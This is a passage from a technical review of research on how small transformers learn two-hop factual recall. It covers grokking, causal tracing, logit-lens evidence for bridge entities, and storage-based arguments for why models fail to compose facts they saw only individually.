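The small transformer whose circuit Biran and colleagues compared with their own findings comes from Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*. To their knowledge, nobody had observed grokking in reasoning over factual knowledge before. They created 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity received 20 of the relations at random, and each of these led to another random entity, which makes 40,000 single facts. The model had to learn one rule:

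$$(h, r_1, b) \wedge (b, r_2, t) \Rightarrow (h, r_1, r_2, t)$$

Here $h$ is the head entity, $b$ the bridge entity and $t$ the answer entity.

The researchers put 95% of the single facts (38,000) in one group and the other 2,000 in a second. Training included all 40,000 single facts, but only composed facts whose two parts both came from the large group. The composed-to-single ratio, φ, is the number of these composed facts divided by 38,000, so at φ = 7.2 the training data contained 273,600 of them. That is just under two fifths of the roughly 720,000 possible combinations, since the bridge of each fact in the large group has on average 19 further facts in that group.

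In-distribution questions pair facts from the large group in combinations that training left out. Out-of-distribution questions pair facts from the small group, which the model saw only individually during training. Since the model trains on the individual facts in both groups, a failure on either kind of question can't be due to a fact missing from training.

The model uses the GPT-2 architecture, with 8 layers and 768-dimensional vectors. Every entity and relation is one token. If "Imagine" were one of the entities, the model would train on "Imagine performer" with the target "Lennon", and perhaps on "Imagine performer spouse" with the target "Ono". Composed facts like the second never include the bridge entity, which here is "Lennon".

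### Fifty times as long

At φ = 7.2, accuracy on the training data passed 99% for both single and composed facts after about 14,000 steps of 512 examples each, or roughly 23 passes through the data. Until then, accuracy on in-distribution questions stayed at or below 9.2%. A random guess among 2,000 entities would be right 0.05% of the time, so the model had learned something that carried over to new questions, but not much. Accuracy on these questions then kept rising and approached 100% after about 50 times as many steps, or more than 1,100 passes through the data. The delay depends strongly on φ and shrinks as φ grows.

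Accuracy on out-of-distribution questions did not rise, even after Wang and colleagues extended training to 2 million steps. The compositionality gap was therefore about 100% for the facts in these questions and almost zero for the other group of facts, though the same model had learned both equally well. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to where in the network the model stores its facts.

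Their test questions combine two facts from the small group, so they can't reveal a difference between the hops. Ye, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?*, repeated the experiment and added questions that take one fact from each group. The model learned to answer questions where only the first fact came from the small group, though later than in-distribution questions, but it never learned to answer any question whose second fact came from the small group.

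Training takes so long because the model has to learn to fit both lookups into a single forward pass, not because composing two facts is hard for a network of this size. In *Compositional Generalization from Learned Skills via CoT Training* (2025), Yao, Ren and colleagues trained a model of the same design on the same kind of data, but taught it to write the bridge before the answer. It reached almost perfect accuracy on in-distribution questions within about 4,000 steps and also improved substantially on out-of-distribution ones.

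### Two lookups in eight layers

Wang and colleagues found that, after grokking, a small set of hidden states accounts for the model's answer. Layer 0 is the input before any processing, and layer 8 is the output.

| Layer | At $h$ ("Imagine") | At $r_1$ ("performer") | At $r_2$ ("spouse") |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Head entity | First relation | Second relation |
| 5 | Little effect on the answer | Bridge entity (Lennon) | Second relation, held back |
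| 8 | Cannot affect the answer | Cannot affect the answer | Answer entity (Ono) |

In the first five layers, attention at "performer" picks up "Imagine" from the position before it, and the model retrieves the fact that Lennon performed "Imagine". After layer 5, the state at "performer" represents Lennon. At that point, the state at "spouse" still mainly represents the relation itself and doesn't yet depend on the song or its performer.

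In the last three layers, attention at "spouse" collects Lennon from the position before it. The model then looks up the fact (Lennon, spouse, Ono), and "Ono" becomes the top token at the output. This is serial recall in the strict sense, because the lookup in the upper layers depends on the result of the one in the lower layers.

The researchers arrived at this picture by elimination. They started with nine states, from three positions at layers 0, 5 and 8. They excluded the final-layer states at "Imagine" and "performer" because there is no later layer through which these could reach the last position. They also excluded the state at "Imagine" after layer 5 because disturbing it had little effect on the answer, which left six states.

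### Testing the links

The researchers mapped the circuit in a model trained at φ = 9.0, using 300 random composed facts from its training data. The model answers these correctly at every stage after it has fitted its data, so they could compare checkpoints from before, during and after grokking.

Their version of causal tracing works in the opposite direction from that of Meng and colleagues, who put a clean state into a corrupted run. Suppose the state to be tested is the one at "performer" after layer 5. The researchers run "Imagine performer spouse" normally and note the answer. They run the input again with a different relation in place of "performer", chosen so that the answer changes, and save the state at that position after layer 5. Then they return to the original input, replace the one state with the saved one, and let the model finish. The causal strength of the state is

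$$\frac{\text{number of examples in which the answer changes}}{\text{number of examples}}$$

and lies between 0 and 1. Using real tokens avoids giving the model the kind of unnatural input that random noise produces.

The strength for the state at "performer" after layer 5 was very low when the model had just fitted its training data, and it grew considerably during grokking. The model presumably first memorized most of its composed facts by linking the three input tokens directly to the answer, and only later began using the state that holds the bridge.

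To check that the model delays using the second relation, the researchers replaced the song or the first relation and looked at the state at "spouse" after layer 5. After grokking, neither replacement changed that state's top token under the logit lens. The state at "Imagine" no longer matters much by then either, so information about the song seems to reach the answer through the position of the first relation. This rules out the last position collecting the song's identity directly from the song's token, a possibility that attention knockout couldn't exclude in pretrained models.

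The logit lens is the evidence for what the states contain. The researchers recorded the rank of the expected token and averaged its reciprocal over the examples:

$$\mathrm{MRR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{1}{\mathrm{rank}_k}$$

A value of 1 means that the token always ranks first. The bridge ranked high at "performer" throughout grokking, while the second relation rose in rank at its own position. Both positions also gave the correct tokens on out-of-distribution questions. The model therefore finds the bridge on these questions too, and fails at a later step.

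Being able to read the bridge from the hidden state is, on its own, weak evidence that the model uses it for a second lookup. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the hidden state at "performer" is the same in "Imagine performer" and in "Imagine performer spouse", as Ye and colleagues point out. Training on the single fact teaches the model to output "Lennon" at that position, so "Lennon" should become readable there in some layer whether or not the model then uses it.

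In the memorization phase, when the model answered hardly any unseen two-hop questions, the logit lens could already read the correct bridge entity from the state after layer 5 in 92.1% of in-distribution cases. After the model had learned to generalize, the figure was 98.8%. Almost all of the change was in how the model used that state, which only an intervention can detect.

The causal tracing is also limited because it counts any change of answer, whether the replacement leads the model to another singer's spouse or only disrupts the model's computation. Ye and colleagues therefore use a stricter form of patching. They take the state at the first relation from one question, such as "Imagine performer spouse", and insert it at the same position in an unrelated question that ends in "birthplace". The test succeeds only if the model then gives Lennon's birthplace, which is the answer to neither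 question. In symbols, the source question is $r_2(r_1(e_1))$, the target question is $r_7(r_6(e_5))$, and the patched model must give $r_7(r_1(e_1))$.

The patch worked mainly at the first relation in the middle layers, and the researchers took layer 5 of 8 as their reference point. In the memorization phase it almost never worked at any layer or position. The patch could also work if the state recorded only the pair "Imagine, performer" without resolving it to Lennon. But a model with such states would have to store what follows from each pair separately, and it could not answer combinations it had never seen. Ye and colleagues also compared states from different questions that share a bridge. These states became more similar, measured by the angle between the vectors, as accuracy on unseen questions rose. "Imagine, performer" and other pairs that lead to Lennon end up with similar states,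 as we would expect if those states represent Lennon.

That representation need not be readable as a word. In another experiment, Ye and colleagues removed the single facts of the large group from training but kept the composed facts built from them and the single facts of the small group. Early in training, the model could name some of the bridges even though it had never trained on those single facts. It soon lost this ability, while its accuracy on unseen two-hop questions continued to rise. The model now represented the bridge in a form it could use for the second lookup but could no longer output. The bridge is therefore readable in the standard experiment partly because the model trains on single facts, and failing to read a bridge in a pretrained model is even weaker evidence that it is absent.

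### Replications

Yao and colleagues provide the most direct replication. They used the same numbers of entities and relations, an 8-layer model and a ratio of 7.2. When they trained without written reasoning steps, they obtained the same learning curve, with no out-of-distribution generalization after millions of training steps. Using the logit lens and causal tracing, they located the bridge at the first relation after layer 5 and the second lookup in layers 5 to 8. The original result is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one training run. The replication is weaker evidence that the circuit is general, because it used the same training recipe and analysis tools.

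Ye and colleagues build on the published code for the original data but use a different patching test, so their agreement about the location is stronger evidence. Chang, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures*, changed the task. Their inputs are also three tokens, but the answer is $f_2(f_1(x_1, x_2), x_3)$, where both functions are random tables over 50 symbols. Training includes no single facts, so the model never has to output an intermediate value.

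After long training on 10,000 examples, inputs with the same intermediate value still formed tight clusters at the second token after layer 3 of 8. The grokked model keeps its bridge at the same token, but two layers later. The clusters show that the model represents the intermediate value, but not that later layers use it. They were tighter where the training data gave more evidence that two pairs of tokens behave alike.

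Other experiments reproduce only the behaviour. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, Venuto and Venuto (2026) used a smaller and denser world of 200 entities and 20 relations. Under the original training scheme, their model learned in-distribution composition, but its out-of-distribution accuracy stayed near zero. *Loop, Think, & Generalize* (2026) also reports that standard transformers trained from scratch struggle to combine facts in this way, while models that run the same layers repeatedly can do it. In *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), a model trained without written steps failed altogether on a two-hop composition task, so success is not guaranteed even on familiar facts.

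A learning curve that looks like grokking isn't enough to identify the circuit either. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that use the same parameters in several layers. One model, trained with certain additions to the data, showed the typical late rise in accuracy, but the logit lens did not reveal the right bridge in its middle layers. The model may have taken another route, or it may have encoded the bridge in a form the lens can't decode.

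### How close is this to a pretrained model?

The small model recalls the facts in the same order that Biran and colleagues found in LLaMA and Pythia. The bridge appears first, at the end of the words that describe it, and the answer appears in a later layer at the last token of the input. The experiment also shows that ordinary training can produce serial recall in a standard transformer even when no one specifies the intermediate step.

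Patchscopes first found the bridge, on average, between a seventh and a third of the way through the pretrained models, whereas the first lookup in the small model takes up five of its eight layers. These measures are slightly different, since the Patchscopes figure records where the bridge first appears and the other records a boundary between two parts of a circuit. In any case, there is no reason to expect an 8-layer model that only recalls facts to divide its layers as a general language model would.

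Word order is a more serious difference. In "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", "spouse" comes before "Imagine", so a model could in principle find the answer, Ono, at "Imagine" and copy it to the final position. The small model's input puts the second relation last. At "performer", the input has not yet specified which fact about Lennon is needed, so the second lookup can only happen at the final position. The input format therefore explains part of the match with pretrained models, and the small model provides no evidence on whether LLaMA sometimes finds the answer at the earlier token.

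The position of the first lookup is less constrained. The small model could have gathered all three tokens at the last position and done both lookups there, but it does the first one earlier. Training on single facts favors this, because "Imagine performer" is the beginning of "Imagine performer spouse" and the model already has to find Lennon at "performer" to complete the single fact. English favors it less strongly, because "The performer of Imagine is" does not begin the two-hop question, and the model only has to predict the answer at "is", one token after "Imagine".

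In pretrained models, Biran and colleagues often found the bridge at the last token as well as at "Imagine". *MicroLens* (2026) reports that the bridge in two-hop recall can be read from the hidden states at two tokens, but that only edits at one of them change the answer. This would fit a circuit whose second lookup depends on a single copy of the bridge, as in the small model.

Giving each entity a one-token name is probably the least important simplification. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment at φ = 12.6 with a first and a last name for each entity, drawn from shared lists so that up to 40 entities had the same first name. The model generalized later when more entities shared a name, but it always generalized. After grokking, a linear classifier could predict the second token of the bridge's name perfectly from the state at the first relation. Larger models needed fewer training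 steps but otherwise behaved the same way.

The random facts matter more because they remove the shortcuts that a pretrained model can take. This makes serial recall easy to see, but it also means the experiment cannot measure how often a model trained on ordinary text relies on those shortcuts.

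## When in training does hop-by-hop recall appear, and is grokking needed?

The small model learns the first lookup before the second. It can find Lennon from "Imagine performer" as soon as it has fitted its training data, but it learns only gradually to use that result to answer the two-hop question.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the model is building its second lookup, in layers 5 to 8, during this time. The causal strengths change smoothly, without reversals. Accuracy on unseen questions rises late, but the circuit does not switch on at any single moment.

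### Why a model would stop memorizing

At the start of this process the model answers practically every training question correctly, so its errors give it little reason to change. Wang and colleagues explain the change by efficiency. A memorizing circuit stores every single fact and every composed fact separately. A composing circuit stores the single facts in the lower layers, plus a second copy in the upper layers of those that serve as second hops. If $A$ is the number of single facts and $A_L$ the number in the large group, from which training builds its composed facts, then

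$$N_{\text{memorize}} = A + \phi A_L, \qquad N_{\text{compose}} \le A + A_L \le 2A$$

At φ = 7.2, memorizing takes 40,000 + 273,600 = 313,600 items. Composing takes at most 80,000, about a quarter as many. The table shows the same calculation for other ratios, using 80,000 items for composing.

| φ | Composed facts in training | Share of possible combinations | Items to memorize | Memorizing ÷ composing |
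|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 | 205,200 | 28% | 245,200 | 3.1 |
| 7.2 | 273,600 | 38% | 313,600 | 3.9 |
| 9.0 | 342,000 | 47% | 382,000 | 4.8 |
| 12.6 | 478,800 | 66% | 518,800 | 6.5 |
| 18.0 | 684,000 | 95% | 724,000 | 9.1 |

Each added composed fact increases the storage needed for memorizing, while the storage needed for composing has an upper limit. At φ = 7.2, a fact such as (Lennon, spouse, Ono) is the second hop of 7.2 training questions on average, and one copy stored in the upper layers is enough for all of them.

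The model has room for either solution, since it quickly fits all 313,600 facts. On this account, it eventually learns to compose because training favours solutions that store fewer associations. Part of that preference comes from weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step. A stored association therefore survives only if training keeps renewing it, and 80,000 associations should be easier to maintain than 313,600. Wang and colleagues think the optimization process has a similar bias. In their experiments at φ = 9.0, generalization came earlier with stronger weight decay and later with weaker weight decay, as it should if this account is right.

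Counting facts is only a proxy for complexity, because it treats all items as equally complex and leaves out the parts of the model that carry the bridge entity from one position to the next, though Wang and colleagues argue that this matters little when there are so many facts. The weight decay result is also weaker support than it may seem, because any account in which memorization depends on large parameters would also predict it.

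### The ratio sets the delay

Raising φ shortens the delay, but it also adds training data, and earlier work had proposed that grokking depends on a critical amount of data. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues varied the number of entities while keeping φ at 9.0. The memorizing and composing counts then grow in proportion, so the relative delay should not change if the efficiency argument is right. The gap between fitting the training questions and answering unseen ones, measured in passes through the data, stayed about the same.

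At φ = 18, the delay almost disappeared, and the model generalized without grokking. It reached 96.7% accuracy on unseen in-distribution questions before its training accuracy saturated, which happened within 25,000 steps, or at most about 18 passes through the data.

Training at φ = 18 included about 95% of all possible combinations, so the test covers only the remaining 5% or so. However, the facts are random, so the model cannot work out Lennon's spouse from the answers to "Imagine performer birthplace" and 17 similar questions unless it uses what the questions share, which is Lennon. Wang and colleagues traced the circuit at φ = 9.0, so accuracy is the only evidence for serial recall at φ = 18, but it is hard to see how else the model could reach 96.7%.

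The original paper's abstract states that transformers learn implicit reasoning only through grokking, and the survey by Pan and colleagues also describes this ability as emerging through grokking. Both statements are too strong, because a footnote in the original paper gives an exception.

Long training is not sufficient either. *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) used 10,000 composed facts built from 5,000 single facts, a ratio of 2, plus another 5,000 single facts that never took part in a composed fact. By the count above, memorizing takes 20,000 items and composing up to 15,000, a much smaller saving than at φ = 7.2. A standard 8-layer transformer still answered fewer than 32% of unseen in-distribution questions correctly after 3,000 passes through the data, nearly three times as many as Wang and colleagues' model needed. The model was also much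 smaller than theirs, with vectors a third as long, which may account for some of the difference.

### Three stages of learning

Ye and colleagues divide training into three stages. The model memorizes its training data, then learns to answer unseen questions built from the large group, and finally learns to answer questions whose first fact comes from the small group. The last stage was so slow that they trained some models for up to three weeks.

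They followed the model's internal states with two measures. For a bridge such as Lennon, they collected the states at the first relation after layer 5 from different questions that lead to him through facts in the large group, and computed

$$\text{cohesion}(b) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\cos(h_i, c_b)$$

where $h_i$ is one of these states, $c_b$ is their average, and the cosine is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. A second measure, alignment, compares states that reach Lennon through facts in the small group with the same average $c_b$. Cohesion rose with accuracy on in-distribution questions, while alignment began to rise later, together with accuracy on questions whose first fact came from the small group.

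This pattern makes sense if the second lookup works only on states close to the usual one for Lennon. States from the small group are at first too far away, although the logit lens can already decode the right bridge from 81.3% of them during the second stage. Once they move close enough, the lookup the model learned for other questions works on them too.

But similar states alone are not enough for accurate answers. When Ye and colleagues trained a larger model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, cohesion stabilized early while accuracy on in-distribution questions rose only gradually. The model already represented the bridge consistently but still had to learn to use that representation. In the small model, cohesion and accuracy happen to rise together, which makes the clustering seem to explain more than it does.

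The final stage also depends on the mix of facts. It appeared when 80% of single facts were in the large group, but not when the share was 50% or 30%, even though φ was the same. It also disappeared when the researchers removed the large group's single facts from training. They argue that those facts tie the state at "performer" to the entity's name, and that the small group's states then move toward the same place. They therefore call the model's success on these questions illusory. That seems too harsh, because the model retrieves a bridge through a fact it never saw in composition and uses it for a second lookup, whatever caused the states to line up.

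Training on single facts mainly speeds up learning. A model trained only on composed facts still learned to answer unseen in-distribution questions, but considerably later. In another run, Ye and colleagues withheld only some of the single facts and kept the composed facts that depend on them. The model still learned to state the missing facts, at about the time it began to answer unseen two-hop questions. In the example, it could work out that Lennon performed "Imagine" from the song's composed facts, because it had learned from other songs how to name him.

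### What the second hop must have seen

The requirement for the second fact is stricter, because the model must have seen that fact as the second hop of some training question, though not necessarily the tested one. Ye and colleagues chose some facts from the large group and removed every training question that used them as the second hop. The model still trained on these facts individually and as first hops. It failed on all unseen questions with these facts as the second hop, while its performance on other questions did not change. The model also learned to use facts as second hops earlier when they appeared in that position more often in training.

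Even that may be more than is necessary. Venuto and Venuto showed their model each single-hop fact a second time, with a placeholder token that moved the relation to the position it has as the second relation of a two-hop question. They added no composed facts from the small group. Accuracy on out-of-distribution questions rose to nearly 100%, again after a long delay. When only the small group's facts appeared in the new format, the model did not generalize to them, presumably because nothing connected the format with the composition it had learned. When both groups appeared in the new format but training included no two-hop questions, the model failed on in-distribution questions as well.

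So training must include examples of composition, and it must present the second fact in a form that connects with them, though not necessarily inside a composed fact. The main world was small, with 4,000 single facts and a ratio of 12.6. In a larger world, presenting only some of the small group's facts in the new format did not produce out-of-distribution generalization.

Exposure also matters when models train on ordinary sentences. *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* compares nine ways of adding to a model's training text, most of which add two-hop statements about some of the invented people in that text. With the best mixture, GPT-2 answered 76% of two-hop questions about people who had appeared in such statements but 1% about people who had not, even though it answered 82% of single-fact questions about the second group. Adding only statements that named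 the bridge did not help, and accuracy was 2%. The 76% may overstate how much the model composes, because some of the tested two-hop facts may have appeared in its training text.

### The same path without the wait

He and colleagues asked whether grokking produces a better model or only takes longer to produce an equivalent one. They trained transformers that share parameters across several layers, using φ = 18. Sharing parameters lets a model eventually answer out-of-distribution questions. The model fitted its training data after about 100,000 steps. During the next 200,000 steps, the logit lens began to show the correct bridge in the middle layers on out-of-distribution questions. Accuracy on these questions stabilized only after a million steps.

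The researchers then trained a model with extra composed facts. Each combined one fact from the small group with one from the large group, so that the tested small-group facts appeared in training as first hops and as second hops, but never with each other. Within 300,000 steps, every correct answer to an out-of-distribution question came with the right bridge in the middle layers, as in the model trained for much longer. He and colleagues conclude that the path already exists for in-distribution questions, and that grokking gradually connects the remaining facts to it. (The shorter run is still three times as long as the original model took to fit its data.)

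He and colleagues also found that accuracy can rise late in training without a readable bridge, so the learning curve alone does not show which circuit a model has learned. This happened in a model that had received extra facts for second hops only. When they fine-tuned their models on 2,000 new single facts, the models with a readable bridge could often use a new fact as the first hop at once, but not as the second. The model without one learned the new facts but could not combine them with old ones at all.

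Much of the apparent conflict with Wang and colleagues arises because the two groups define grokking differently. Wang and colleagues mean the late rise in accuracy on in-distribution questions in a standard transformer, at ratios where the model memorizes first. He and colleagues mean the late rise in accuracy on out-of-distribution questions in a model with shared parameters. They chose a ratio of φ = 18, where Wang and colleagues had already found that in-distribution generalization arrives with almost no delay. A model that has not yet grokked in He and colleagues' sense may therefore have already finished the process that Wang and colleagues describe.

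The idea of connecting more facts to an existing path also fits the third stage that Ye and colleagues found, in which states from the small group move towards states that the second lookup can already use. It does not fit their second stage, because at φ = 7.2 a standard transformer that has just fitted its data has no working second lookup to connect more facts to.

The claim that grokked and non-grokked models follow identical paths also has weaker support than the claim that a second lookup forms during training. He and colleagues identify the circuit by whether the logit lens can read the bridge entity. Ye and colleagues' model would nearly always meet that standard on in-distribution questions, even while it was still memorizing. Accuracy on unseen combinations makes serial recall plausible in He and colleagues' models, but only an intervention on the bridge entity could confirm that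 the grokked and non-grokked models use it in the same way.

### Training on every word

The studies that use Wang and colleagues' world train the model only on the last word of each fact, whereas a language model learns to predict every word. Zhang and Chen examined this difference. After "Imagine's performer's", the next word might be "spouse" or "birthplace", so the model has to predict a relation at the point where representing Lennon would be useful.

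Their standard transformer answered almost no out-of-distribution questions, whether it was trained on answers alone or on every word. They therefore built models that run the same layers twice and pass the predicted bridge to the second pass as an ordinary input word. In the design that did best under both kinds of training, all six runs trained on answers alone ended between 96% and 100% on out-of-distribution questions. With training on every word, accuracy peaked at 78% on average and then fell, and individual runs ended between 14% and 86%. The model still recalled both single facts during this decline, and the loss arose in the second hop.

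More training can therefore undo composition as well as produce it. The decline occurred on facts that training never composed, in an architecture designed for the experiment, so it isn't direct evidence that ordinary language models will lose combinations that their training text supports. But it is a reason to doubt that the steady improvement in the answer-only experiments shows what happens in long pretraining.

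### Raising the ratio on real questions

If φ determines whether a model composes facts, one could add composed facts to real training data until φ is high enough. Abramov, Steinbauer and Kasneci (2025), in *Grokking in the Wild*, tried this with 2WikiMultiHopQA, a Wikipedia-based question set where φ is only about 0.5. They also estimate that if facts connect entities at random, φ for two-hop facts cannot rise much above the average number of facts per entity. φ could reach 18 in the synthetic world because each entity had 20 facts.

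In one study, researchers used language models to write additional facts and questions, some of them factually wrong, and trained an 8-layer transformer from scratch for up to 300,000 steps. For comparison questions, such as whether two places are in the same country, they expanded the data from 120 single facts and 60 composed facts to 1,000 and 8,000, which gives a ratio of composed to single facts (φ) of 8. For composition questions, which chain relations, they expanded it from 200 single facts and 100 composed facts to 800 and 5,000, which gives φ = 6.25.

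The model trained with the additions answered 96% of out-of-distribution comparison questions correctly, compared with 59% for a model trained without them. These questions have yes-or-no answers, so 59% is not far above guessing. On composition questions, the model with the additions reached 93% in distribution but only 7% out of distribution, where the model without them reached 3%. Its accuracy did not jump late in training. These figures are from the best of three runs, which the researchers say differed by one or two percentage points.

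The large gain is therefore on questions that don't require serial recall. A model comparing the countries of two places can look up both at once, since neither lookup depends on the other's result. Wang and colleagues found such a parallel circuit in a model trained on synthetic comparisons, and that model did generalize out of distribution.

The 93% on composition questions could come from serial recall, as it does in the synthetic world at a similar ratio. But real questions about nationalities or spouses also leave more room for guessing from names and common answers, and Abramov and colleagues interpret the figure as strong memorization of familiar patterns. Pan and colleagues cite the work as evidence that added data can raise φ above the threshold for forming a circuit, but Abramov and colleagues did not look for the bridge inside their models and leave logit lens analysis to future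 work.

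## Does a model have to store each fact twice?

A model looks up the second fact after it finds the bridge, so that fact has to be available in a later layer. If a model stores the fact that Lennon's spouse is Ono only in layers it has passed by the time it finds Lennon, it can't use that fact to answer "Imagine performer spouse".

The same fact can also be the first hop of another question, such as one about the birthplace of Lennon's spouse. The model must then retrieve Ono early enough to leave some layers for her birthplace. Suppose the model stores each fact $f$ only once, in layer $\ell(f)$. Then every pair of facts in which the second starts from the entity where the first ends must satisfy

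$$\ell(f_1) < \ell(f_2)$$

Facts about songs, performers and birthplaces can meet this requirement, because a birthplace doesn't lead back to a song. Facts that form a loop can't meet it. For example, Lennon's spouse is Ono and Ono's spouse is Lennon, so each fact would have to come before the other. Loops are very common in a world of random facts, where any entity can lead to any other. The obvious solution is two-stage composition, in which the model keeps one copy of its facts in the lower layers and another in the upper layers.

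*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (Ravfogel, Yehudai et al., 2026) describes this solution mathematically, along with an alternative. For $N$ entities and $R$ relations, the paper constructs a transformer that answers $k$-hop questions using $k$ layers, each with a lookup table large enough for all $NR$ facts. The alternative stores the answers in the vectors that represent the entities. The vector for "Imagine" would already contain "Ono" as the answer to "performer, spouse", and the layers would only have to select it. This avoids repeating facts across layers, but the vectors must grow in proportion to $R^k \log N$. With 200 relations, each vector would need room for 40,000 two-hop answers.

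Ravfogel and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the size of the attention and MLP parameters. If the entity vectors are small, this bound is roughly the amount of information in one complete set of facts. The proof therefore shows that a model with small entity vectors has to store the facts in its layers, but not that it has to store them twice.

### Facts missing from the upper layers

The two-copies argument explains why Wang and colleagues' model failed on out-of-distribution questions. The model had trained on the facts in the small group individually, and one copy of "Lennon spouse Ono" is enough to answer "Lennon spouse". Nothing in training rewarded a second copy in the upper layers. When the model reaches Lennon by layer 5 in a two-hop question, the remaining layers don't contain the fact about his spouse. The argument also fits Ye and colleagues' finding that the model can eventually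 use a small-group fact as the first hop but not as the second.

Wang and colleagues tested the explanation by making the last four layers use the same parameters as the first four. Any fact stored in the lower half is then available in the upper half too. At φ = 12.6, this model learned to answer out-of-distribution questions, though much later than in-distribution ones. The task and data were the same, so the improvement must come from sharing the parameters. But sharing them also affects how the model learns, which could be part of the reason it improved.

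*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the original experiment and examined what the upper layers do. For single-fact questions, one matrix could convert the state at the relation after layer 5 almost perfectly into the final state, so the model had already found the answer by layer 5 and the upper layers only prepared it for output. The same kind of conversion worked much less well on two-hop questions, where the upper layers still have to combine the bridge with the second relation.

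They then trained only the layers from layer 5 upwards on the small group's single facts. These layers received pairs of hidden states, one for the entity and one for the relation, instead of words. The extra training included no two-hop questions, but it substantially improved accuracy on those whose second fact came from the small group. Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that the upper layers had learned to turn states into outputs rather than to reason with them. However, the same layers could already look up the second fact when it came from the large group. They probably lacked the small group's facts in a form they could use, which the extra training supplied.

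Besides lacking a second copy of a fact, a model may fail to combine two facts because it represents the bridge entity differently as the output of one and the input of the next. *Feature Resemblance* (2026) studies a simplified model that trains on single facts and on identity examples, which map a bridge entity to itself, as in "Lennon" to "Lennon". The paper proves that the model can combine two facts when training includes the identity examples but not otherwise. The examples help because they make the model represent the bridge similarly in both roles. *Unveiling the Mechanisms of Multi-Hop Reasoning in Transformers via Identity Bridge* (2025) studies identity examples in a model with a single layer, which can't store a fact in both an earlier and a later layer. To learn to chain three facts, that model needed two-hop facts in training as well as single facts and identity examples.

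### Looking up both facts at once

Comparing two entities also takes two facts, but neither lookup depends on the other. Wang and colleagues trained a model on facts about 1,000 entities. Each entity had 20 attributes, such as age, and each attribute had one of 20 ordered values. A composed fact about age is that the first entity is younger than, older than, or the same age as the second. The researchers put 90% of the single facts in the large group and 10% in the small one, and again built the training comparisons only from the large group.

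At φ = 7.2, the model again had to keep training long after fitting its training data, but this time it also learned to answer out-of-distribution questions. It could compare two entities even when neither of the relevant facts had appeared in a training comparison.

By layer 5, each entity's value is available at that entity's own token. The upper layers compare the two values and choose among three labels, which the model has prepared at the attribute's token. After grokking, the state at the second entity did not depend on which entity came first, so the model looks up the two values in parallel. Both lookups use the lower layers, where the model also stores the facts it has seen only individually, so it needs only one copy of each fact.

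In a harder version, Wang and colleagues left the small group's single facts out of training and added comparisons between entities from the two groups. The model had to infer the missing values from these comparisons. It reached 99.3% accuracy on new comparisons between small-group entities and could also state most of the missing values when asked directly, as expected if single-fact questions and comparisons use the same stored values.

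The contrast between composition and comparison fits the two-copies argument well, but the tasks also differ in other ways. A comparison has three possible answers, while a composition question has 2,000. The experiment with shared parameters is better controlled because it uses the same composition task throughout.

### Three ways to store the answers

If a model stores its facts twice, it should need more parameters than one that stores them once. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025), in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*, used this to work out how small transformers answer questions such as "Who is Bob's mother's boss?" They invented between 1,000 and 250,000 people, each with 17 relations to other people and 4 properties (birth city, birth date, employer and university). The relations were random, so someone's child did not have that person as a parent.

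The first hop is always one of the 17 relations, and the second can be any of the 21 attributes (the relations and properties together). The researchers consider three algorithms, where $e_1$ is the head entity, $r$ the first relation and $a$ the attribute asked for.

| Algorithm | Items stored per person | Answers a new combination of facts it has used in the same positions? | Can use a fact in a position where two-hop training never showed it? |
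|---|---|---|---|
| One table, $h(e_1, r, a)$ | 17 × 21 = 357 | No | No |
| Two functions, $f_2(f_1(e_1, r), a)$ | 2 × 21 = 42 | Yes | No |
| One reused function, $f(f(e_1, r), a)$ | 21 | Yes | Yes |

The table $h$ memorizes each two-hop answer separately. With two functions, the model stores Bob's mother in $f_1$ and her boss in $f_2$. With one reused function, it looks up both in the same place, which Johnston and colleagues believe a transformer cannot do within a single forward pass. (The 42 is slightly generous, since the four properties never serve as first hops and $f_1$ could leave them out.)

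To compare these algorithms with a real model, the researchers measure information in bits. Choosing one of $|V|$ equally likely values takes $\log_2 |V|$ bits, so in a world of 1,000 people, naming somebody's boss takes about 10 bits. Let $B$ be the total for one person's 21 attributes, $N$ the number of people and $N_0$ the number of possible names. The information in the data is then

$$E_{\text{reused}} = N(\log_2 N_0 + B)$$
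$$E_{\text{two functions}} = N(\log_2 N_0 + 2B)$$
$$E_{\text{table}} = N(\log_2 N_0 + 17B)$$

The first term is there because the model also has to learn which names exist. With $4 \times 10^{11}$ possible names, this takes about 38.5 bits per person. For 1,000 people, the three algorithms need about 208, 377 and 2,919 bits per person, not counting the four properties.

A model that has learned its data imperfectly contains less than this. For single-fact questions, Johnston and colleagues estimate its information content as

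$$C = E_{\text{reused}} + 21N \cdot \mathbb{E}[\log_2 p]$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the right answer, averaged over all questions. If the model is always right and certain, the second term is zero and the content equals the information in the data. If it only guesses, the second term cancels the bits for the answers and leaves only those for the names. For two-hop questions, the researchers first estimate how much of the error belongs to each lookup, using the fact that both have to succeed.

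Dividing the content by the number of parameters gives bits per parameter. Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li had earlier found that well-trained transformers can store about 2 bits per parameter, whatever their architecture. If this is a general limit, then in models that are short of space, an estimate based on the right algorithm should be close to 2 bits per parameter, while one based on the wrong algorithm should be too high or too low.

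### What the storage measurements show

Johnston and colleagues trained transformers with 250,000 to 15 million parameters, typically for about 10 million steps. Most of the models had four layers. Every fact appeared as a single-fact question, and there were ten two-hop questions for each single-fact question.

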